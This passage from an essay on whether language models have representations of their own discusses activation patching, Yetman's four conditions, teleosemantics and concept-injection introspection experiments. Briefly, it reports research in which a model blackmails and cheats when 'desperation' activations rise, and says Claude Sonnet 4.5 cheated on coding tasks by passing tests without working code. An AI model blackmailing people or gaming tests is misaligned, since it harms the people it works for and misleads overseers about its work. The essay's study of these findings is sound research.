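Whether a departure from natural activity matters depends on the claim. A change in behaviour is enough to support the claim that an engineer can prevent blackmail by subtracting "desperation". The claim that desperation normally leads the model to blackmail needs more support. Some support comes from the small size of the added vector, and some from the rise in desperation's activation, without intervention, before the model cheats. The experiment on preferences added vectors at half the typical size of the activations, so the objection that the activity was unnatural is stronger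 there.

### Borrowed routes and backups

Patching can even make a state look important when the network doesn't use it. Grant and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Makelov and others, in which a patched direction combined a part that later layers ignore with a part that is normally dormant. A variant of the robot shows how this works. Register B holds −1 for "left" and +1 for "right", and is still connected to nothing. The builder also added an override, O, which always stays at 0. A positive value in O would make the robot go right, and a negative value would make it go left.

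Suppose an experimenter patches the diagonal direction halfway between B and O. In the current run B is −1 and O is 0, and in the run that supplies the new value B is +1 and O is 0. Replacing the diagonal component changes (−1, 0) into (0, 1). Because O is now 1, the robot goes right. The patch works every time and in both directions because it copies some of the information in B into O, even though the robot normally uses neither B nor O to find food.

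Patching B and O separately would show that the result is misleading. Neither patch would have any effect, because the motor ignores B and copying O only replaces 0 with 0. Checking whether the patched values occur in ordinary runs would also reveal the problem, since O is never 1 in those runs.

Backups cause the opposite mistake, making a component that the network uses look unused. Millière and Buckner note that experimenters can switch off many of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, with little effect on its performance. Some of these heads may do nothing, but others may do something that another component can take over, as in the robot whose motor follows the majority of three registers. Harding raises the same worry about interventions in early layers, because the many layers that follow may cancel the effect.

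She suggests first measuring the effect on the *next* layer, by converting that layer's activations directly into a prediction as if it were the last layer. This could detect a component's contribution before a backup component hides it. Experimenters can also disable several components together.

Even the way of disabling a component affects the result. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define a component's effect as

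effect = m(component at its natural value) − m(component set to *v′*)

where *m* is some measure of the output. The replacement *v′* might be zero, an average over many inputs or the value from another run, and each choice can make different components look important. Zero seems the most neutral, but it need not be. If zero volts in register A sends the robot left, then setting A to zero doesn't delete its information about the food, but makes it permanently "left".

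### What a convincing test combines

Showing that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" would take several kinds of evidence, because each test has its own weakness. Probes that score badly on random tags can locate layers where the part of speech is readable. Deleting that information there should damage judgments that depend on parts of speech, do more damage than a random deletion of the same size, and leave other judgments alone. Changing the encoded part of speech from noun to verb, or from verb to noun, should shift those judgments in the corresponding direction, and correcting it where BERT has encoded it wrongly should correct the judgments that follow. The edited activations should stay within the range that ordinary sentences produce, and the effect should pass through components that are also active on those sentences. If deletion has no effect, researchers should check for backup mechanisms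 before concluding that BERT doesn't use the information.

Mueller and colleagues add that a good explanation should hold for a wide range of inputs and involve as little of the network as possible. Fitting an edit to sentences about dancing might have picked out a direction for dances, and trying the edit on "John baked cakes" would reveal this. An edit that rewrites most of a layer could change the verdict for many reasons.

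These tests may still leave it unclear which property the activations represent. In "John danced waltzes", "waltzes" is both a noun and the object of the verb, and these two properties often occur together. The researchers could use sentences that separate them, such as ones in which a noun is the subject. But if every edit that changes the information later layers get about one property also changes the information they get about the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

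## When an artificial agent's representations are its own

If BERT passed all these tests, it would be using information about parts of speech. A pocket calculator also uses information in this sense, since changing one of its stored digits changes the answer in the expected way. Yet many people would say that the calculator's states stand for numbers only because people read its display that way. Are language models in the same position, or can some of their states represent things for the models themselves?

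### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that these models have representations of the kind that cognitive scientists attribute to animals. On his account, an internal state R of a system S represents a feature *z* if it meets four conditions:

1. **Information:** R carries information about *z*, so the mutual information I(R; *z*) is above 0.
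2. **Exploitability:** S can use this information, which means that S's behaviour towards *z* can depend on R in a way that fits R's content.
3. **Behaviour:** using the information enables S to behave robustly with respect to *z*, so that small changes in the circumstances don't upset the behaviour.
4. **Role:** R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman explains the conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets. He can exploit this information if he can navigate by the map, but not if he can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but nothing he does with the map has anything to do with ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink. Yetman claims that the four conditions are sufficient together, but leaves open whether every representation has to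 meet them.

The rival view is that language models work like enormous look-up tables, which pair stored inputs with stored outputs. A table of products up to 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so Yetman looks for tasks that a table couldn't handle. One is Othello, since Li and colleagues' network could handle an opening that wasn't in its training data. Another is a test in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model the names and red, green and blue values of 60 colours from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from a different part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the experimenters had paired names and values at random. They also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every colour the wrong values but preserved the relations between colours. The model scored 36%, although these pairs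 are unlikely to have been in its training data.

Someone could defend the look-up view by allowing approximate matches. A translation program that has never encountered the word "kitty" might still produce the French *chaton*, because "kitty" shares most of its letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman answers that the program would then be comparing the word with stored representations of spelling. That seems right, but it also shows how easy his conditions are to meet, since the program might represent letter pairs without representing kittens.

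Yetman doesn't think good performance proves anything by itself. He imagines Maha, who is driving home from work when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from work. If she gets home with the children, she may have had a map of the area in her head, but she may also have tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. We have to look inside the system to tell these explanations apart. Yetman uses probes to check the first two conditions and interventions to check the other two, and concludes that the Othello network meets all four.

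### A map held the wrong way round

Yetman's conditions are close to Harding's, but he disagrees with her about tasks and error. Harding's criteria say whether a state represents something relative to a task. Yetman objects that having a map of Toronto should help to explain how he gets from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because his own third condition depends on robustness, and he accepts that whether behaviour counts as robust varies with the task and the environment; Maha's habit of turning right, for example, is robust in one town but useless in the next.

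The disagreement about error matters more. Harding requires that a state be able to misrepresent, and Yetman does not. He imagines using a map with its north pointing south, and turning right only half of the time the map calls for it. He would reliably fail to reach his destination, but he would still have a map. Someone whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well if they never leave them. Because accurate representations can lead to failure and inaccurate ones to success, Yetman concludes that error shouldn't be part of the definition.

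These examples do pose a problem for one of Harding's tests, in which an experimenter corrects a state and checks whether the output improves. Correcting a misprint on a map won't help a driver who is holding it the wrong way round. In the robot with crossed leads, correcting register A from "left" to "right" makes the output worse, because the robot then goes away from the food instead of towards it.

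But the examples don't show that something could represent without being able to be wrong. Yetman says the second map gets everything except the highways wrong, so he is already applying a standard of correctness to it. He has refuted only the idea that correctness can be inferred from success. Dropping the error condition also creates a problem. Register A carries information about the food and about the sensor, and the robot's behaviour depends on both, so A seems to meet all four conditions for either content. Yetman acknowledges that he has no account of what fixes the contents of language models' representations, or of whether they concern the world or only text.

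### Meaning on loan

Some very simple devices also meet the four conditions. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) discusses a thermostat with a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms up. The thermostat seems to meet all four conditions, because the bend carries information about the temperature, the switch responds to it, the room stays comfortable in varied weather, and the strip is part of the reason it does. Yetman probably wouldn't welcome this result, since he introduces representations by contrasting them with reflexes and feedback loops.

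Müller says that the strip represents the temperature *for us*. He compares it to a rock hanging from a tree at an Australian club, beside a sign explaining that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. The rock indicates the weather to people because they have decided to read it that way. The strip has the function of measuring temperature because people use thermostats to control heating, and if they used them for something else, the strip would seem to lose that function. Müller contrasts this with a state that represents because of its own function in a larger system, though he doubts that we can take such functions for granted.

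John Haugeland's terms for this contrast are "derivative" and "original" meaning. A road sign has derivative meaning, because it depends on people who already mean things. Their thoughts are supposed to have original meaning, which depends on nobody else's interpretation. John Searle argued that computers have only derivative meaning. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for answering Chinese messages in Chinese. His answers might be perfect, but he wouldn't understand them. A common reply is that the whole system of man and instructions might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and still not understand Chinese.

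That exchange is about understanding, and representation requires less. The cells in Searle's visual cortex that respond to edges don't understand edges, but most neuroscientists would say they represent them.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* gives a newer version of the objection. On this view, the same words can mean different things on different occasions, and the speaker's intentions settle which meaning applies. Language models lack the necessary intentions, so their sentences mean nothing. But this argument is only about sentences. A state in a frog's brain can represent a fly without anyone intending it to, so a model's internal states might have content even if its sentences don't. If those states do have content, it is harder to rule out that some of them work as intentions.

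### Whether every explanation starts too late

A good account of how a machine could acquire meanings of its own would answer Searle. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that any existing theory can supply one. Wu asks how a system with no representations first acquires some, and sets a high standard for what counts as a representation: the state must be directed at something, the system must use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and a mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an observer.

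Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content by the selection of states that guided behaviour well. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't require representations. But a state can be selected for guiding behaviour only if other parts of the system already use it as a guide, and Wu argues that this use is what a theory of origins has to explain. An earlier round of selection might explain the use, but then the same question arises about that round. Wu finds the same pattern in four other traditions in the philosophy of mind, and concludes that they only postpone the question.

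Much depends on what "as a guide" means. The Othello network starts with random weights, and even then its later layers respond to its earlier ones, as any part of a machine responds to the part next to it. Training then makes many small adjustments that tend to improve the predictions. We can describe the whole process in terms of numbers, correlations and wrong predictions, without ever saying that one layer *takes* another's activity to be about the board. By the end, some activations have the history and the use that teleosemantics requires.

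Wu's reply to moves of this kind is that a physical description doesn't explain why the final states count as representations. But according to teleosemantics, they count because representing is just having this history and this use. Someone may think this definition is wrong, but that doesn't make it circular.

Wu uses language models as an illustration and doesn't claim to show that they lack representations. The evidence comes from evaluations published in 2023 and 2024, in which models did worse when a problem's logic and wording weren't paired in the familiar way. Those models are now old. People also reason worse about unfamiliar material, and we don't conclude from this that they lack representations.

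### Training as a source of function

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that training can do for a network what selection and learning do for an animal. It begins with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two people on separate islands message each other in English through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so when it sends the word "coconut", it seems to mean something only to the islanders. Language models trained on text appear to be in the same position.

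Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The first requirement is easy to meet, because people write about the world and a model trained on their texts picks up some information about it. The model gets this information indirectly, but most people can also think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have told them about it.

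For the second requirement, they rely mainly on the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common method, people rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The developer trains a second model to predict these rankings, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. If people rank true answers higher, training tends to preserve internal states that help produce such answers by carrying information about the facts, and those states then have the function of carrying that information. A model that often gets things wrong can still have such states, just as the beaver's slap means danger despite the false alarms.

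On this view, people are part of the explanation of how the states got their contents, but the states have those contents whether or not anyone interprets them. Breeders chose sheepdogs partly for how the dogs respond to sheep, and we don't conclude from this that a sheepdog's perception of sheep belongs to the breeder.

Coelho Mollo and Millière restated the argument on the Brains Blog in 2026. Wojciech Kryszak asked in a comment how a fine-tuned model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it works. In both cases a person judges what counts as success. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's two requirements, the controller may well represent what it controls. Accepting this seems better than insisting on a deep difference, since they don't claim that a system with such states understands anything or has a mind.

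### About the world or about text

Before fine-tuning, a language model only learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the text determines whether each prediction is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that this training can still give some of the model's states the function of tracking the world. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict many descriptions without memorising each one. Their main example is the Othello network.

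Even if the network tracks things only in order to predict text, that doesn't settle what its states represent. A frog detects flies in order to eat, but its visual states aren't about eating. Neander's rule about means and ends also seems to favour the view that the states represent the board rather than the list of moves, because the network responds to the moves as a means of working out the position.

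But Othello is a poor test of whether a model represents the world or text. Given the rules, the list of moves determines the position, so any fact about the board is also a fact about the list. To separate the two, we need cases where the text is wrong. Suppose most books give the wrong year for a battle. Training on those books rewards the model for predicting the wrong year, so it preserves the states that track what books say.

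*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* extends this to fine-tuning. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, as shown by their texts and ratings. If the people who rank the answers have read the same books, they will prefer the wrong year too.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers use ratings to get true answers, so truth is what the model's states are for. But this appeals to what developers want, and the states' contents would then derive from the developers' purposes, like the function of the strip in the thermostat. If we appeal only to what training rewarded, the contents are the model's own, but they may be about human opinion.

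This dilemma is less serious when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a computer runs a model's code and rewards the model when the code passes a set of tests, a popular mistake earns no reward. Even then, the model's states may be about passing the tests rather than about working code. The tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated show that these can differ. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models that learn from images, body positions and movements together. Some of these models' states survive training because they help the robot change its surroundings in the right way. Attaching a text model to a robot's body wouldn't have this effect unless the model also learned from the body's successes and failures.

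The answer may therefore vary between states within the same model. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that some contents may not match any human concept, because a network's training rewards different things than human life does. "Text" and "world" might then both be poor descriptions of what a state represents.

### Asking the model about its own states

Most of the states discussed so far could represent something without the system having access to that fact. Someone might say that a representation is fully a system's own only if the system can also notice the representation. A language model will readily talk about its thoughts, but it learned from texts in which people talk about theirs, so such talk is no evidence that it is reporting its internal states.

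*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a genuine report of an internal state. First, the report has to be accurate. Second, it has to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. If a model says it is a language model because it was trained to say so, its report is accurate but fails this criterion. Third, the state has to influence the report from within the network, which excludes a model that infers its state by reading what it has already written. Fourth, the model has to represent the state *as* its own before reporting it, though Lindsey doesn't test this directly.

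The experiments use a method called concept injection. For each of 50 concepts, Lindsey made a vector by recording a model's activations as it read "Tell me about" followed by a word for the concept, then subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. While the model read the question and answered, Lindsey added one of the vectors to its activations. Another model graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, affirm that there was an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identify the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned oceans, for example, might simply have inferred the injected thought from its own writing.

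Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, so its success rate was low but well above what guessing would produce.

Lindsey tested several other explanations. One was that the vectors made the model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, but they didn't have this effect on unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". Another was that the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it mention the concept. When the instructions allowed it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

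In one failure, Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean" and the model answered that it detected nothing, then added that the ocean was calm. The concept was affecting its output, and its report about itself was wrong. Stronger injections could take over the answer completely or turn it into nonsense. The result also depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers showed any sign that the model had noticed the concept.

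Noticing an injection and identifying it may be separate abilities. When injected with very strong random vectors, which stand for nothing in particular, the model reported a thought on 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no pattern. A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), grades the two abilities separately. It also tells the model that half of the trials are controls, which makes it easier to tell whether the model says "yes" only because it expects an injection.

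Causal dependence alone adds little to the idea of a state's being *for* the system. Suppose the builder of the robot fits a lamp that lights up whenever register A holds "left". The lamp's report is accurate, depends causally on the register, and doesn't pass through the robot's movements, but nobody would say that the lamp makes the register's content more the robot's own. Any such contribution has to come from Lindsey's fourth criterion, for which the evidence is only indirect. To report detecting an unexpected thought, a model has to do more than produce the concept, so some part of it probably registers that something is out of place.

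In another, more suggestive experiment, Lindsey inserted an odd word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually treated the word as an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. So the model uses its earlier activations as a standard for whether the output was right, rather than judging only from the text of its answer.

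This comes close to the kind of mismatch Wu asks for, one that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation. However, a simpler check, such as one on how well a word fits the activity before it, might produce the same result without any representation of an intention. Lindsey also warns that injection puts the network into conditions that never occur in normal use.

### Four systems compared

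Suppose a language-model agent works on a software project over several weeks and retains nothing between sessions except a file of notes. It writes that a test is broken and should be skipped, and in later sessions it reads the note and skips the test. If someone edits the note, the agent's behaviour changes to match. If someone repairs the test, the note becomes false, and the agent wrongly skips the test until it checks and corrects the file.

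The file therefore does much of what a memory does. The agent may be the only one who ever reads the note, so it would be strange to say that the note represents the test only for human readers. But by Lindsey's third criterion, a report based on the note wouldn't be introspection, because it would depend on the model's own written output. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the bearer of content in such a system is the underlying model, one of its parts, or the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools over time. The whole arrangement seems the best answer here, because the note has its effects only as part of it.

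The table shows what each main account seems to imply about whether a system has states that represent or mean something for the system itself. The bacterium in the table swims towards food, and its chemical state reflects recent changes in the food concentration around it.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Language model answering one prompt | Agent that rereads its notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
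| Causal use (Yetman) | yes, it seems | yes | yes, for some states | yes, including the notes |
| Function from selection or training (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | only if design counts as selection | yes | yes, though perhaps about text or opinion | yes; for notes, if training or feedback favoured useful ones |
| Information needed to survive (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | almost none | yes | none, if it runs on regardless of the answer | only if its notes affect whether it keeps running |
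| Causal power over itself (integrated information theory) | no | unknown | no, on an ordinary computer | no, on an ordinary computer |
| Original meaning (Searle) | no | no, if it has no mind | no | no |
| Reports that depend on its own states (Lindsey) | no | no | sometimes | sometimes, but not by reading notes |

The bacterium does better than the language model on survival but worse on self-report, so the accounts don't place the four systems on a single scale. They disagree because they address different questions. Yetman wants to explain behaviour, Kolchinsky and Wolpert want to know what a system needs, and integrated information theory is about experience. The notes change the verdict less than one might expect, but they add a longer timescale, since a false note can mislead the agent for weeks and the agent can discover and correct it.

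### Belief, consciousness and moral status

A positive verdict in the first two rows means that a developer can attribute a wrong answer to a false internal state, look for that state, and expect changing it to alter the agent's behaviour predictably.

A system can represent something without believing anything. Yetman's examples of representations are things like feature detectors, which work without the person being aware of them. He mentions an account of belief by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that also requires accuracy, coherence and uniformity. The two had earlier trained probes to separate true from false statements in an early Llama model. The probes did well on statements without "not", but their accuracy fell sharply on statements with it, in some cases to below chance. They had probably detected something that usually correlates with truth in simple sentences. A belief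 that Paris is in France should rule out the belief that it isn't, but a state that merely correlates with truth need not do so. These results don't show that newer models lack beliefs, but finding that a model represents Paris doesn't settle whether it has any.

Going from representation to consciousness requires a larger inference. Brains contain many representations that nobody experiences, and the thermostat seems to meet Yetman's conditions, though nobody suspects it of having feelings. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having content doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Lindsey makes no claim about subjective experience. Of the accounts in the table, only integrated information theory implies that a system meeting its criterion is conscious, and that criterion doesn't depend on how well the system represents its surroundings.

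Moral status depends on more than representation. On many views a being matters morally if it can suffer, and on others if it has interests or desires. Desires may require representation, since a system that can't represent an outcome can hardly want it. But a thermostat's temperature-sensing strip doesn't give the thermostat a moral claim on anyone, and few people think a bacterium's need for food gives it one.

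It would help if we could ask the system what its states represent. Lindsey's results suggest that some answers may depend on real internal states, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all as imitation. The results also suggest caution about the details of those answers. Opus 4.1 often described an injected concept as feeling intrusive or out of place, but Lindsey could check only that the concept was there, not that it felt like anything.
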